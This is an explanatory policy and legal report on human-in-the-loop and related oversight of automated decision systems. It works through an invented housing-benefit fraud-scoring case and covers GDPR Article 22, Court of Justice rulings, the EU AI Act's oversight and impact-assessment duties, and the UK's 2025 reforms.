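# Human-in-the-loop, sensor-in-the-loop and system-in-the-loop oversight as safeguards for fundamental rights

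## What the loops are and which rights they should protect

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an automated system prepares a decision and a person must act before it takes effect. Public agencies, banks and employers use it when software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. Lawmakers rely on it to keep such software from violating the rights in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, equality and a fair remedy. In related arrangements, a person monitors the system and can intervene, or a second automated system provides a check. The terms developed in several fields at once and are still used inconsistently, so two organisations can both report a "human in the loop" while offering very different protection to the people affected.

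The rest of this report uses one invented example. A national agency pays housing benefit to 100,000 households a month. Each month, a machine-learning model compares every claim with employers' wage reports, the population register and the agency's records of past irregularities, then gives it a risk score. The model flags the 2,000 highest-scoring claims as possibly irregular. Ten reviewers check the flagged claims, about ten each per working day. A reviewer can let the payment go ahead, ask the household for documents or suspend the benefit. One claimant is a cleaner with two part-time jobs, whose employer reported two months' wages in a single month, so the cleaner's income appears to have doubled. The model flags the claim, although nothing is wrong with it. The question is whether anything will catch this false flag before it leads to a suspension.

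### From the control room to policy

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator acts on the difference. The action changes what the sensor measures next, which makes the process a loop. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives the example of a building whose climate control responds to temperature and occupancy readings without a person approving each adjustment.

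Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who worked on remotely operated machines, used the term "supervisory control" for what happens when a person joins such a loop. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes his definition, in which the computer closes the loop by itself while one or more operators program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. On the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience, which together involve much more than pressing "approve".

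From there the phrase passed into the study of how people use computers, where, as Rahwan recounts, researchers built interfaces that determine when to involve the user. It later took on another meaning in machine learning, where the human in the loop could be a worker who labels training images or anyone who helps train a spam filter by marking an email as spam. These people improve a model, but they are not in a position to stop it from harming someone.

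Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, recall that the early expert systems MYCIN and DENDRAL, of the 1960s and 1970s, were designed to keep human intervention to a minimum because it was seen as inefficient or inconsistent. They write that public failures had changed this view by the mid-2010s, including the racially biased results of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. Lawyers, meanwhile, knew the phrase "human in the loop" from the debate on autonomous weapons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe three roles that one person now holds. The operator who prevents harm comes from aviation, the person who authorises a grave act comes from the weapons debate, and the person whose corrections become training data comes from machine learning. They are writing about users of AI agents, but the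 benefit agency's reviewer could easily hold all three roles without anyone having decided it.

This vocabulary entered European policy in 2019, when the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve proper oversight.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the control engineer's loop does not fit decisions about people. In Sheridan's loop, information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back out to the actuators. Decision systems lack this return path. When the agency suspends the cleaner's benefit, the payroll office receives nothing that would lead it to correct the wage report, and the model receives no feedback that it was wrong. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish a control loop, in which the person acts by default, from an information loop, in which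 the person is only kept informed. A reviewer who only receives a list of suspensions is in an information loop, even if the procedure manual says otherwise. The paper's title refers to using "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its weaknesses. Statutes and contracts will go on using the phrase, so people who work with them can hardly avoid it. The missing return path is a defect, but an agency can repair it by sending corrections and successful appeals back to whoever runs the data and the model.

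### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Under a human-in-the-loop procedure, the agency's system drafts a suspension, and a reviewer signs, changes or rejects it. The household keeps receiving its payments until the reviewer decides. datos.gob.es uses nearly the same example, in which the system extracts data from a benefit application, checks them against other records and drafts a resolution, and an employee decides and signs.

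In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system suspends the benefit by itself while a reviewer watches and can reverse the suspension. The portal recommends this when there are too many cases for people to look at each one.

Human-in-command is oversight at a higher level, by the people who decide what the agency may use the system for, set its limits and the acceptable level of risk, audit its results and can switch it off. In the benefit case, this is the director, who set the number of flags at 2,000 and could end the programme at any time, but may never see an individual claim.

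Papers use these terms differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie them to risk, with on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems and in-the-loop review for medium- and high-risk ones. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but by the definitions above that researcher is in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision, which includes many people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately do not require the individual to be good at the job, because the laws they survey often do not ensure this either. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes setups called human-in-the-loop that range from trivial monitoring to a single action at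 the end to involved interaction.

Someone who finds "human in the loop" in a contract or an impact assessment can clear up most of the confusion about what it means by asking what happens to a case when the human in the loop does nothing.

### A gate or a switch

The taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines being in or on the loop by cause and effect instead of position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process would produce its decision anyway, but they could step in to prevent, modify or override it. The paper calls the first kind of involvement constitutive, because the person's act is part of what makes the decision, and the second corrective. It compares them to a gate and a switch, respectively.

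The difference is easy to miss on older scales of automation, which rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. These levels are adjacent, but they have opposite results for the cleaner if no reviewer responds in time. Suppose the agency allows 48 hours and the reviewer is ill or swamped. The household keeps its rent money if a suspension needs approval, but loses it if the suspension goes ahead unless a reviewer vetoes it.

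Baum and Laux then divide corrective involvement by when it happens:

- Synchronous: the person can intervene before the decision takes effect. A batch review counts as synchronous even if it takes a week, as long as the agency releases nothing until the review is over.
- Asynchronous: the person looks at logs or samples afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future.
- Anticipatory: the person sets limits beforehand, for instance a rule that the system may never suspend a household with small children, and revises them in the light of experience.

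Only synchronous involvement can change the outcome for the claimant whose file is open. A monthly audit that reveals the problem with double wage reports will help next month's claimants, but the cleaner has already missed a payment. An agency that relies on audits alone therefore needs another way to correct past decisions.

Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The agency's reviewers are a gate for suspensions, but not for the earlier step, in which the model alone picks 2,000 claims out of 100,000. That choice determines which households come under suspicion, and a household that receives a demand for three years of bank statements is affected by it even if a reviewer later clears the household. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, where no human is in the loop if the task is only to move the cabin, but the passenger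 is if the task includes choosing the floor. An organisation can thus truthfully describe the same procedure as human-controlled or as fully automatic.

The most contentious part of the taxonomy is its account of oversight. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who can consciously monitor operations and intervene to reduce the system's risks substantially. They class this as a form of on-the-loop involvement. A reviewer who must click "approve" on every file is a component of the process, and one who clicks out of habit is not overseeing it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review AI answers to students, adopts this account.

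Oddly, under a strict reading of the definition, reading every file with care does not make a reviewer an overseer. Baum and Laux answer that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that the roles conflict, because someone whose work keeps the process running has less distance from it. They suggest adding a second, independent person at a level where patterns across many cases become visible. The reviewer's role matters less to a claimant than the reviewer's power to find and undo a mistake. Still, the warning is sound, and it distinguishes taking part in a process from checking it, which official documents tend to conflate.

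The same paper also distinguishes two arrangements by how independent the reviewer's check can be. In a complementary arrangement, the reviewer could reach the same judgement without the system, for example by reading the claim file and ringing the employer. In a hybrid arrangement, the reviewer reasons using the system's representation of the case and could not have formed the judgement otherwise. A reviewer who has spent two years looking at "income anomaly" markers may come to use the model's criteria for what counts as an anomaly, even when overruling it. The paper acknowledges that the distinction is one of degree.

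### Sensors, systems and society

The abbreviation SITL makes matters worse, since people expand it in at least three ways: sensor-in-the-loop, system-in-the-loop and society-in-the-loop.

"Sensor-in-the-loop" and "system-in-the-loop" are mainly engineering terms, in which "in-the-loop" usually marks the real component that testers connect to a simulation. In a sensor-in-the-loop test, engineers feed artificial scenes to a real camera or radar and watch how the driving software responds. In a system-in-the-loop test, they connect actual equipment, such as part of a communications network, to a simulated environment. Drone developers also use the abbreviation SITL for software-in-the-loop, in which flight software runs against a simulated aircraft. All these tests are meant to find faults in equipment. Neither sensor-in-the-loop nor system-in-the-loop has a settled meaning in the protection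 of rights, so a reader who finds either term in a policy document should ask for a definition.

As working definitions, system-in-the-loop oversight means that an automated component checks another system's inputs or outputs and can flag, hold or stop a decision. Sensor-in-the-loop oversight is a form of this in which the check uses live measurements from a device or a software probe. In the benefit agency, a small program that compares each wage report with the dates of the pay period, and holds any flag based on two months' pay recorded in one month, would be a system in the loop. It would have protected the cleaner without any action by a reviewer. A probe that measures each night whether the full wage feed has arrived, and blocks new flags if it has not, would be a sensor in the loop.

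Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that oversight can come from other technologies as well as from people, and that technology is preferable where the volume of information and the accuracy required are far beyond human ability, as in monitoring an electricity grid. They see human oversight as the usual choice where automated supervision alone cannot meet complex aims. An automated check can be a gate or a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, but it cannot listen to a claimant or be held responsible for a mistake.

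Rahwan proposes society-in-the-loop, in which the people affected by a system help set its goals and monitor whether it keeps to them. This works on a different scale from review by an individual.

### The rights at stake in the benefit case

Several rights in the EU Charter bear on the agency's system, and each can fail in its own way.

| Right | Charter article | How the agency could violate it |
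|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 1 | It stops a family's rent money on the strength of a score, and no one at any point considers the family. |
| Private and family life | 7 | To test whether couples really live apart, it collects electricity readings from every claimant. |
| Protection of personal data | 8 | It keeps the doubled wage figure in the cleaner's file after learning that the figure is wrong. |
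| Non-discrimination | 21 | The model scores foreign-born claimants higher because past investigators looked at them more often. |
| Good administration | 41 | The suspension letter mentions an "irregularity", gives no reasons and leaves no chance to reply beforehand. |
| Effective remedy | 47 | The appeal takes eight months, and the household loses its flat in the second. |

Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions. National agencies have much the same duties under general principles of EU law and under national administrative law.

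Dignity is the hardest of these to define. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the argument that automated decisions offend it. In the strong version, a significant decision by machine treats a person as an object, and human involvement itself shows respect. In the weak version, human involvement matters because of what the human does, such as hearing the claimant's side or weighing the context. Crootof and colleagues note that the strong version has critics, citing the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who called it "neo-Luddite". The weak version is more useful for designing oversight because one can check whether a reviewer heard the claimant, while a reviewer could satisfy the strong version by signing the decision without hearing the claimant or helping anyone.

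The violations in the table also happen at different moments, which limits what a reviewer at the end of the process can do. A reviewer may well catch the doubled wage. Rahwan gives a similar case, in which a typing error makes an applicant too young for credit and a person notices from the photograph that the applicant is an adult. But the intrusion from the electricity readings is complete before any reviewer opens a file. Discrimination may also be invisible to a reviewer, because each of the ten files they see that day can look reasonable even when foreign-born households are overrepresented on the list of 2,000. Nor can a reviewer shorten the queue at the appeal tribunal. A reviewer at the point of decision therefore mainly protects against mistakes that show in a single file.

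### Why have a person there at all

Corrêa and colleagues find three arguments in the literature that link human oversight to fairness. A person can correct errors and bias, bear responsibility, and attend to individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the human, some of them less noble, such as preserving jobs or proving that someone did something.

MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud, illustrates the case for correcting errors. According to Crootof and colleagues, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged those who failed to answer and began to take money from their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these determinations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer had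 taken part. After a class action, the state agreed in 2017 to involve a person in every fraud determination.

Judging by those numbers, reviewers seem to have caught some errors. The numbers don't show how much of the gap the reviewers produced, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. A process that wrongly accuses 44 people in every 100 is also not a good model. Later evidence suggests that human reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them. Wilson and colleagues report a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Adding a human lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the combination gained when it was not.

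One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without looking for evidence against it. A reviewer who sees "high risk: income anomaly" and signs without opening the wage report is showing this bias. As a system improves, checks find errors less often, and it becomes more natural to stop checking. datos.gob.es asks whether monitoring a model still makes sense once it is 99 per cent accurate. In an agency with 100,000 claims a month, the remaining one per cent is 1,000 households. The strength of the bias depends a good deal on how the reviewer sees the result.

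Accountability can be a reason to keep a person in the loop even where the person adds no accuracy. Software has no legal personality, cannot be made to pay compensation and is not deterred by sanctions. If a named official signs the suspension, the household has someone to hold responsible, and the official has a motive to take care. This argument only works if the official had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. Without these, Crootof and colleagues warn, the official becomes a "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for a person blamed for a failure he or she could not have prevented. Those who designed, bought or configured the system then escape blame. In the benefit agency, the reviewer would be disciplined for the cleaner's suspension, and nobody would ask who decided that each reviewer should clear ten files a day.

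The remaining reason is that rules and models are designed for typical cases. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need care at home, and extends the deadlines. A reviewer might learn in the same way that a claimant's "second adult in the household" is a sister who came to nurse a dying parent, so the suspicion was unfair even though the data were correct. Crootof and colleagues point out that this kind of attention has a drawback. If every official tailors every decision, similar cases are no longer treated alike, which is also unfair and is a problem automation was meant to reduce.

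These purposes call for different people and different powers. A reviewer checking for wage errors needs access to payroll data but does not need to meet anyone, while one hearing about people's circumstances needs a way to phone them and the discretion to depart from the rule. Agencies seldom write down which purpose they want a reviewer to serve, and until they do, nobody can tell whether the reviewer is succeeding.

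### Why this is data governance

For a long time, data governance was largely about who owns a record, where it is stored and how long the organisation keeps it. Current definitions are broader. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes accountability among its elements and applies it throughout a system's life, from assigning roles at the start to monitoring inputs, checking for data drift (a gradual change that makes an old model unreliable) and keeping logs that an auditor can follow.

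Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that classical governance covers only the first of seven states through which information passes: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. The list is their own working vocabulary, not an established standard, but it fits the cleaner's case closely. The agency collects a wage report, retrieves it for the monthly run and transforms it into an income trend. The model infers a risk, the software generates a letter, the file stores the flag, and the payment office acts on it. The wage report contained an ordinary error, and each later state brought that error closer to affecting the household's rent. Darapaneni and colleagues accordingly distinguish control over access, which here governs who may read the wage report, from control over action,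 which governs what a system may do on the basis of the report and here includes a reviewer's power to refuse a suspension.

The reviewer's decisions become training data if the agency later retrains its model on past outcomes. Each suspension that a reviewer approved without proper scrutiny is then treated as a confirmed irregularity. The cleaner's false flag would thus make the next version more likely to flag people with two jobs and uneven pay.

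## Deciding whether the law requires a person

No general rule of EU law requires a person to approve every automated decision. The closest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which restricts important decisions about people that are fully automated. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties on how organisations design and use high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. The housing benefit agency therefore needs to know first whether Article 22 covers its suspensions, then what the AI Act will add.

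In a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU listed three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies. Together with the exceptions, they give an organisation four questions to work through:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it have a legal effect on that person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?
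3. Did someone take a meaningful part in making it?
4. If no one did, does the law allow the decision anyway, and on what terms?

Article 22 does not apply if the answer to question 1 or 2 is no, or if the answer to question 3 is yes. The agency has to answer the questions separately for its flags, document requests and suspensions, because the answers can differ.

### Is there a decision about a person?

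The GDPR does not define "decision", and in the SCHUFA case the Court read the word broadly enough to include a credit score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

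The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. According to a commentary on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on this finding because it was less clear that a score by itself could be a decision. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the score, and the lender generally would not have the information to give one.

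In the benefit agency, suspending the cleaner's payment is plainly a decision. The agency would probably call the flag mere preparation, much as SCHUFA described its scores. Its position is stronger than SCHUFA's in one respect, because it both calculates the score and decides the claim, so the household can ask one body for both explanations. The judgment concerned a score that one organisation sends to another, so applying it to a score used in-house is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, since the household gains nothing else from having the model and the reviewer in the same agency.

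The agency can start by counting how many of its 2,000 monthly flags end in a suspension. The flag has much the same role as OQ's score if reviewers suspend 1,900 households, but not if they suspend 300. The Court set no threshold. A high figure is a reason to look at how reviewers reached their decisions, but it does not prove that they merely follow the model, because careful reviewers would also agree often with an accurate one.

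### Is the effect legal or similarly significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties. Suspending a benefit that a household is entitled to by statute does this, so the agency can settle this part of the test quickly.

"Similarly significant" covers decisions that do not change a person's legal position but still affect them greatly. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. No one has a legal right to a particular loan or job, but being refused one can change a person's life.

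The agency's requests for documents fall somewhere in between. Asking for one payslip within a month is a nuisance. Demanding three years of bank statements, and stopping the benefit if the household misses the deadline, comes much closer to a significant effect, especially if the suspension is automatic. Michigan's MIDAS questionnaires worked like this. An agency should therefore assess a request together with the consequences of not replying.

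### Did someone take a meaningful part?

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add a person who simply approves the results. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

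Courts have also examined whether human review was more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's blocking of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff reviewed these cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

On paper the agency's reviewers pass, because they can clear a flag as well as confirm it. Some facts would change that assessment:

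- The reviewers see the risk score but cannot open the employer's wage report.
- A reviewer needs a supervisor's permission to clear a flag, but not to confirm one.
- A suspension takes effect after 48 hours if no reviewer has responded.

In the last case, nobody has taken part in the decisions that go through by default, however many reviewers the agency employs. The test applies to each decision, not to the procedure as a whole, so the agency could make some suspensions with meaningful human involvement and others without it in the same month. It can tell them apart only if it records who opened which file and what they did.

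### What the Court expects of an individual review

The GDPR does not describe what a good review involves. The Court of Justice gave its fullest account in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 judgment on another law, the EU directive on airline passenger data. Under that directive, airlines send passenger data to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares the data with databases and preset risk criteria, and a person must review every match individually before the unit passes it on.

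The review mattered because, according to Commission figures before the Court, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five of every six people flagged by the automated check were false matches. At that rate, about 1,670 of the 2,000 households the agency flags each month would have done nothing wrong.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules, and the unit must have objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the automated processing does not discriminate. The unit must document the review so that others can verify whether it was lawful. The authorities that receive the result must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

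The judges also ruled out machine-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. They were concerned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had matched a particular passenger, which could leave the passenger without an effective remedy in court.

This judgment does not bind a benefit agency directly, but a court could well apply similar reasoning to one. The Court derived its conditions from the Charter rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy, which a housing benefit claimant also has. Under that reasoning, an instruction to "check the claim for irregularities" would be too vague. Reviewers could not check for discrimination from single files alone, so the agency would also have to show them figures for the whole list.

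### When nobody took part

Article 22 prohibits important decisions that are solely automated unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court of Justice of the EU described the rule as a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the person invokes it, so the agency must comply even if nobody complains.

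The agency has no contract with the cleaner, and consent is a poor basis because someone who needs the benefit to pay the rent can hardly refuse, which leaves a statute. The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes a law may authorise, but in the SCHUFA judgment the Court set demanding conditions for such a law. It must provide for sound statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and measures against discrimination. At a minimum, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The processing must also satisfy the GDPR's ordinary principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary.

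An old statute may not meet these conditions. The German court doubted that the provision SCHUFA relied on was adequate, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation, and the Court of Justice left the question to that court. By the same logic, a general power to "process claims electronically" might not cover an automated suspension. A further limit applies to sensitive data, such as a disability recorded in the claim file. The agency may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case.

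Article 22 can thus lead an agency to involve a person either before a suspension or after it. An agency that wants to stay outside the prohibition needs a reviewer who takes a real part in every suspension before it happens. An agency that relies on an exception may suspend first and provide a person afterwards to those who ask. The cleaner would keep the rent money under the first arrangement but might have to challenge the suspension to get it back under the second. The later section on letting affected people correct the system covers how such a challenge works.

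### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, even those made by a simple rule in a spreadsheet. Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the product, requiring the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. An agency can therefore comply with one and break the other. If it buys software with an excellent override function that its reviewers never use, its decisions are solely automated even though the product complies. If its reviewers decide every case properly, Article 22 does not apply, but the software must still meet Article 14.

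The agency's model is very probably high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does something minor, such as a narrow preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, economic situation or similar characteristics, which the agency's model does when it gives each claimant a risk score.

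Under the basic duty in Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the provider must supply suitable interface tools for this. A monthly spreadsheet of flagged names without reasons would be hard to defend as such a tool.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality in Article 10. A provider should therefore not use oversight as a substitute for fixing a faulty wage feed.

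Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the benefit case, the software company might make the system hold every suspension until a reviewer acts, and tell the agency to have a second team examine a sample of cases.

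Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

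The last two would let a reviewer save the cleaner's claim. For a benefit system, a safe halt should presumably mean that payments continue while the software is off. The word "enable" weakens this paragraph, because the provider must make these things possible but cannot make the agency's staff do them. That is mainly up to the deployer, whose staffing duties under Article 26 come up in the later section on the reviewer's time, training and authority.

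Paragraph 5 goes further, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in footage from a railway station. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second officer who only countersigns the first officer's finding has not separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this requirement is a gate, while the override and the stop button in paragraph 4 are switches. No other part of Article 14 makes a decision conditional on human approval.

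The two-person rule has a large exception. EU or national law can set the rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where most people would expect to meet this technology. The rule also does not apply to software that only confirms a person's claimed identity. If the agency checked the cleaner's face against the cleaner's own passport photo at login, one reviewer or none would satisfy paragraph 5.

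### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on the kind of system and when it first reached the market, according to the official text, which the Future of Life Institute publishes as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

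| Kind of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly after that date |
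| Earlier systems intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rules on earlier systems are generous to private firms. According to recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market. A bank could apparently buy a credit-scoring product in 2029 and use it without Article 14 applying, if the vendor had lawfully sold the first copy before December 2027 and left the design unchanged. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

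If the public agency's housing benefit model is already running, the agency and its software provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply, or less time if they significantly change the model's design after 2 December 2027. Article 111, which contains this rule, does not specify whether retraining a model on new outcomes counts as a significant design change, so the agency would be wise to get the provider's answer in writing.

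None of this postpones Article 22 of the GDPR. The amended Act states that it leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two provisions on using personal data to correct bias and to test systems. The cleaner already has the right not to be subject to a solely automated suspension, so deployers have duties before December 2027.

### Assessing the effect on rights beforehand

Before scoring claims, the agency must carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. One trigger is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this provision is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Adding a reviewer may therefore take a decision outside Article 22, but the agency must still do the assessment.

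The document must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out the measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the agency must consult the data protection authority before it begins the processing.

Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which will apply from the same dates as the other high-risk duties. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort job applications is not covered, although it will usually need the data protection assessment.

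Under Article 27 the agency must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the supervisory authority of the results. In the part on oversight, the agency can replace "a caseworker reviews every flag" with facts someone can check, such as how many files each reviewer handles, which records they can open, and what happens to a claim if nobody reviews it.

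Regulation 2026/1744 lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers a duty under Article 27. The AI Office, the Commission's body for the Act, is to produce a template questionnaire. Reusing the assessment saves work, but a data protection assessment may well cover in detail who can read the wage reports and omit the risk that a household loses its flat while it waits eight months for an appeal.

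That risk is realistic, judging by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The agency interviewed people who develop or use such systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many did not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. They tended to consider data protection and, to a lesser extent, discrimination, but overlook other rights. Interviews cannot show what share of organisations is unprepared, but they suggest that a template alone will not be enough, because someone at the housing benefit agency has to know which rights to look for.

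### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They specify, as the EU text does not, that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in a part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words but cover only decisions with an adverse effect.

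Under both sets of rules, anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The more a suspension rests on the risk score, the more the agency will need to show about what its reviewer contributed. Parliament also let ministers adjust the definition by making regulations that treat particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

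UK law has changed the consequences of lacking meaningful human involvement even more than the test for it. In the EU, a significant decision made without such involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is now generally lawful if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides four safeguards: telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, giving them access to human intervention and allowing them to contest the outcome. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British housing benefit agency could therefore automate many suspensions that an EU agency could not, though perhaps not those based on a claimant's disability.

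The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the new provisions in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Under this guidance, organisations ask whether a system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*. This test is close to the EU's, and the ICO also interprets "decision" broadly.

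The guidance is a consultation draft and gives the regulator's provisional view. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft in May, mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), a law firm's analysis, expected the code before the end of the year.

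Some of the evidence comes from an ICO study of recruitment at over 30 employers, published on 31 March 2026 and summarised in A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO spoke to the employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process.

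Many employers did not realise this. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that they described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect deciding. The study covered about 30 employers, too few to show how common this is across the economy, but it shows how an organisation can get question 3 wrong in good faith and then fail to provide the safeguards because it believes it does not need them.

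Suppose a tool scores 500 applications and a recruiter carefully reads the best 50. The recruiter is deeply involved in choosing whom to interview, and may sincerely report that a person makes the decisions. But the tool has rejected the other 450 candidates without anyone reading their applications. Unlike the unread claims at the benefit agency, which are paid, unread job applications usually fail. An employer should therefore trace what happens to a candidate at the bottom of the list before it calls a ranking tool "decision support".

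### The pending changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft replaced the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It also widened the contract exception so that it would have applied even if a person could have taken the decision. In *The Digital Omnibus*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, said this weakened a key safeguard.

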